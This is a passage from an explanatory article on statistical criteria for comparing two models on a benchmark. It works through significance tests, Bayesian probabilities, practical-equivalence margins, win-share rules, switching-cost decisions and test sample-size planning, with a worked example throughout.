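| 95% test | 0.082 | p = 0.34, not met |
| B wins at least 75% of repeated comparisons | depends on repeats | not established |

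### The 95% test

The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.042 to 0.122. This includes zero, so the test does not establish that B is better. The test's 5% false positive rate does not depend on what anyone believed about the models beforehand.

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that machine learning should abandon null hypothesis significance tests. One of its objections is that nothing justifies the 0.05 threshold, and that using it lets researchers "shift the responsibility to the unsubstantiated traditional habit". This is true, but it applies equally to the 0.95 threshold in the paper's own method. A shared convention still has some value, because researchers who must use it cannot pick a threshold that suits their results.

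Their more serious objection is that no two classifiers are exactly equal, so a large enough test will find a significant difference between almost any pair. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a related method called AODE on a hepatitis dataset. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of their 100 repeated results and 0.048 with all 100. The difference became significant, although it was almost certainly smaller than one percentage point.

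### The probability that B is better

Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, a benchmark of 500 physics problems, report how confident they are that each model outperforms each other model:

probability that B is better = Φ(lead / √(SE_A² + SE_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4 with a standard error of 1.71, and OpenAI's o3 scored 46.3 with a standard error of 1.72. The lead of 3.1 has a z-score of 1.28, so the probability that Gemini is better is 90%. For Model B, the formula gives the 83% calculated earlier.

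A 90% probability is not conclusive, because the same lead has a two-sided p-value of 0.20. Even a 95% probability requires a z-score of only 1.645, so this criterion is looser than the 95% test. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same problems. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the probability for Gemini would rise to 96%.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, derive the same formula using Bayesian methods. They ask each model every question several times and start by assuming that, for each question, every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. They then update these chances using the answers and average them over the questions to get the model's score and its standard deviation. The resulting probability applies only to the questions in the test, because the calculation leaves out question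 noise.

The method estimates the chance of success on an item at 2/3 after one correct answer and 1/3 after one wrong answer. Averaged over the 200 items, this turns model A's accuracy of 0.80 into an estimate of 0.600 and B's 0.84 into 0.613, each with a standard deviation of 0.017. The probability that B is better on these items is 71%. If each model gave the same answers five times in a row, that probability would rise to 99%, but the probability that B is better on similar items would still be 83%.

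Hariri and colleagues also give two different rules for declaring a winner. The first requires a z-score of 1.645. The second requires that the two 95% intervals not overlap, which for equal errors means a z-score of 2.77 and a probability of 99.7%. Readers who adopt the method need to choose between these rules.

Most people want to know how likely it is that one model is better, which a p-value does not tell them. However, this probability depends on how plausible different gaps were before the test, and B's 83% assumes that all gaps were equally plausible. It also leaves out the size of the gap. A lead of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0005 gives a 98% probability that the leader is better, though hardly anyone would notice the difference.

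### A difference large enough to matter

Benavoli and colleagues take the size of a difference into account by defining a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, they suggest one percentage point either way. They then calculate the probabilities that the first model is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent. They reach a decision only if one of these probabilities exceeds 95%.

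| Margin | B better by more than the margin | Practically equivalent | A better by more than the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.03 | 59% | 36% | 5% |

Neither margin leads to a decision about A and B.

Benavoli and colleagues tried the method on five classifiers and 54 datasets, which gave 540 comparisons. Each comparison used 100 cross-validation results. The training sets overlapped, so the researchers used a standard error about 3.5 times as large as for 100 independent results.

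| Result of the conventional test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The method's main advantage shows in the 74 cases in the second row, since a non-significant result alone cannot show that two models are equivalent. The method also did not classify the models as different in 57 of the 199 significant results. On a small benchmark, though, it can require a smaller lead than the conventional test. With A and B's standard error, it requires a lead of 0.079, compared with 0.082 for the 95% test, because its 95% probability applies in one direction only.

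The margin is hard to choose. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses the same region of one point either way, but acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct. The quality of the answer key is one guide, because raising accuracy beyond the level of labelling error has little practical value, as Camacho (2025) points out in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*.

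A demand for a relevant difference can also be vague. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, a post about clinical trials, warns people who make this demand to specify exactly what they are asking for. "B must be better by at least 0.01" could mean that B's measured lead must exceed 0.01, which it does, or that the real lead must exceed 0.01 with 95% probability, which has not been shown.

A narrow margin also requires a very large test. Even if A and B had identical scores on 200 items, the probability that their true scores were within 0.01 of each other would be only 19%. Raising that probability to 95% would take about 13,000 items.

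### The share of repeated comparisons that B wins

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, judge a learning method by how often it beats its rival. They train both methods many times, each time with a new random split of the data and new seeds, and calculate a confidence interval for the share of comparisons that each method wins. They consider a method better if the lower end of its interval is above 0.5 ("significant") and the upper end is above 0.75 ("meaningful").

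If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a method that wins 75% of comparisons has a true mean score 0.95 standard deviations higher than the other's. The threshold is therefore close to one standard deviation, but it applies to the difference between the true means, and the researchers must separately rule out chance.

Model B won the only test, which is almost no evidence about the share of tests it would win. If its real lead were exactly 0.040, B would win 83% of independent 200-item tests. But the 95% interval for the lead corresponds to shares between 16% and 99.8%. The lower end is well below 50%, so B fails the first condition.

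In simulations based on five machine-learning tasks, with 50 comparisons each, the criterion had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues compared it with a rule that required an average lead of about two standard deviations, the typical size of published improvements. That rule missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, and much of the difference comes from its higher threshold. A method with a real lead of two standard deviations wins 92% of comparisons, so the rule would usually miss methods that win between 75% and 92%.

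The second condition is weaker than it looks. A method that wins 33 of 50 comparisons has a measured share of 0.66, with a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.79. It passes, although its true share is probably below 0.75. Requiring the measured share to reach 0.75 would be closer to what most readers expect.

The share also depends on the size of the test. With a real lead of 0.01, B would win 59% of 200-item tests and 78% of 2,000-item tests, so the same trivial advantage could fail on one benchmark and pass on another. Computing demands are a further obstacle, and few researchers could train a large language model even twice. For 100 repeats, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours when they tuned the methods' settings afresh each time, and 21 hours when they tuned them once.

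### When someone has to choose

All four criteria can leave the comparison undecided, but a company that needs one of the two models now must still choose. If A and B cost the same and the company uses neither yet, B is the better bet because its expected F1 is higher. Ignoring that difference because it isn't significant would mean choosing without using the evidence.

The argument is well known in health economics, where Claxton (1999) applied it to health care technologies in *The irrelevance of inference*. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* describes the argument that a decision should depend only on the average net benefit of each option, whether or not the difference is significant. A significance test guards against declaring a winner between equally good options, but choosing either one does no harm if they also cost the same.

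*Decision curve analysis* makes the same case for models that predict patients' outcomes. Showing a significant benefit would often take samples in the millions, and patients would meanwhile go without models that probably help them. The paper recommends using the model with the higher estimated benefit and letting the uncertainty guide further research. Similarly, a statistician choosing between two bus routes should take the one that looks faster on the data so far, then record how long the trip takes.

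**Switching costs.** Suppose the company already uses Model A, and each 0.01 of F1 is worth $10,000 to it over the period it will use the model. B's lead is then worth an expected $40,000.

| Cost of switching | Lead needed | Decision with a lead of 0.040 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | above 0 | switch to B |
| $30,000 | above 0.03 | switch to B |
| $50,000 | above 0.05 | keep A |

This table takes the measured lead as the best estimate of the real one, so it leaves out the standard error. If real gaps between such models are typically about as large as the standard error, the best estimate is only half the measured lead, or 0.020. The expected gain then falls to $20,000, which is less than the $30,000 switching cost, so the company should keep A. It would need a measured lead of more than 0.06 to switch.

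Computing time can also be a reason to choose a less accurate model. In one of Camacho's examples, a basic statistical method took 1.3 seconds to validate, while a more accurate version took 16.9 seconds. Someone who has to rebuild the model constantly might reasonably prefer the basic method.

**Published claims.** An author can report B's lead with its standard error without deciding whether B is better. A wrong claim also does much of its harm to other people, which is a good reason to use a stricter standard for a publication than for a purchase.

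How much stricter the threshold should be depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. Benavoli and colleagues show that their 95% threshold follows if a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad. If no verdict counts as a loss of 1, a verdict with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), which is below 1 only when p exceeds 0.95. If a wrong verdict were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 80%, and B's 83% would be enough. Nobody has measured this ratio for benchmark claims, so 95% remains a convention, but anyone who adopts it is assuming a ratio of 20.

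### Planning a test

Evaluators can work out before a test how small a difference it is likely to detect. Miller turns the sample-size formula round to give this difference, which for 80% power at the 0.05 level is:

**smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference**

The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors. If the real gap were exactly that large, half of all measured gaps would fall below the threshold by chance. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the real gap puts 80% of them above it.

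For A and B, the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 × 0.0417 = 0.117, nearly three times B's lead of 0.040. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so detecting a real gap of 0.040 would take 200 × (0.117/0.040)², or about 1,700 items. The paired column below uses the standard error of 0.025 from the earlier breakdown of A's and B's answers.

| Real gap in F1 | Items needed, independent errors | Items needed, paired |
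|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1,700 | 600 |
| 0.02 | 6,800 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 27,000 | 9,700 |

These figures assume that half the items are positive, so the first entry requires about 850 positives. If only 10% of items were positive and both models kept the same precision and recall, the test would need about 8,500 items.

The calculation should use the smallest gap worth detecting. Planning a new test around B's measured lead is risky because the real lead may be smaller. If it is 0.02, a test with 1,700 items has only about a 29% chance of detecting it.

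Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that researchers in language processing had largely ignored statistical power. For several tasks in GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests, most attempts to show an improvement over the best existing model would have had too little power. Power was higher in machine translation, where a typical test of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one point in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference.

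Evaluators who cannot add questions can sometimes get more information from the ones they have. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (With the corrected question variance of 1/12, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.) Partial credit can also help. Qiu and colleagues give up to 60 points out of 100 for a formula that is nearly right, and estimate that this makes their 500 problems as informative as about 1,500 scored only as right or wrong. Gemini's lead over o3 has a z-score of 1.28 with partial credit and 0.75 without. But the two scores measure different things, and DeepSeek-R1 is slightly ahead of o3-mini with partial credit but slightly behind on accuracy.

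The 80% target is also a convention, and Senn mentions commentators who consider conventional power requirements excessive. Ranking two models correctly takes fewer items than showing a significant difference between them. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, defines the probability that a benchmark of a given size ranks two models correctly. If B's real lead is 0.040, a 200-item test ranks B first 83% of the time, and about 590 items would raise this to 95%. Ranking close models still takes a lot of data. When Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 0.608 and 0.621 on 30 questions, they needed 199 answers per question to rank them correctly about 95% of the time.

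A company can instead decide how many items to add to a test by estimating what the extra items are worth. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected net benefit with it minus the expected net benefit without it. In the example with a $30,000 switching cost, if every gap was equally plausible before the first test, switching to B has an expected net benefit of $10,000 but a 41% chance of losing money. Knowing the real lead exactly would be worth about $12,000, because the company could avoid a switch that would lose money.

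Suppose each new labelled item costs $5. Another 400 items would be worth about $9,200 and cost $2,000, while another 1,500 would be worth about $11,100 and cost $7,500. The best number is around 400, far fewer than the 1,700 that a test with 80% power requires.
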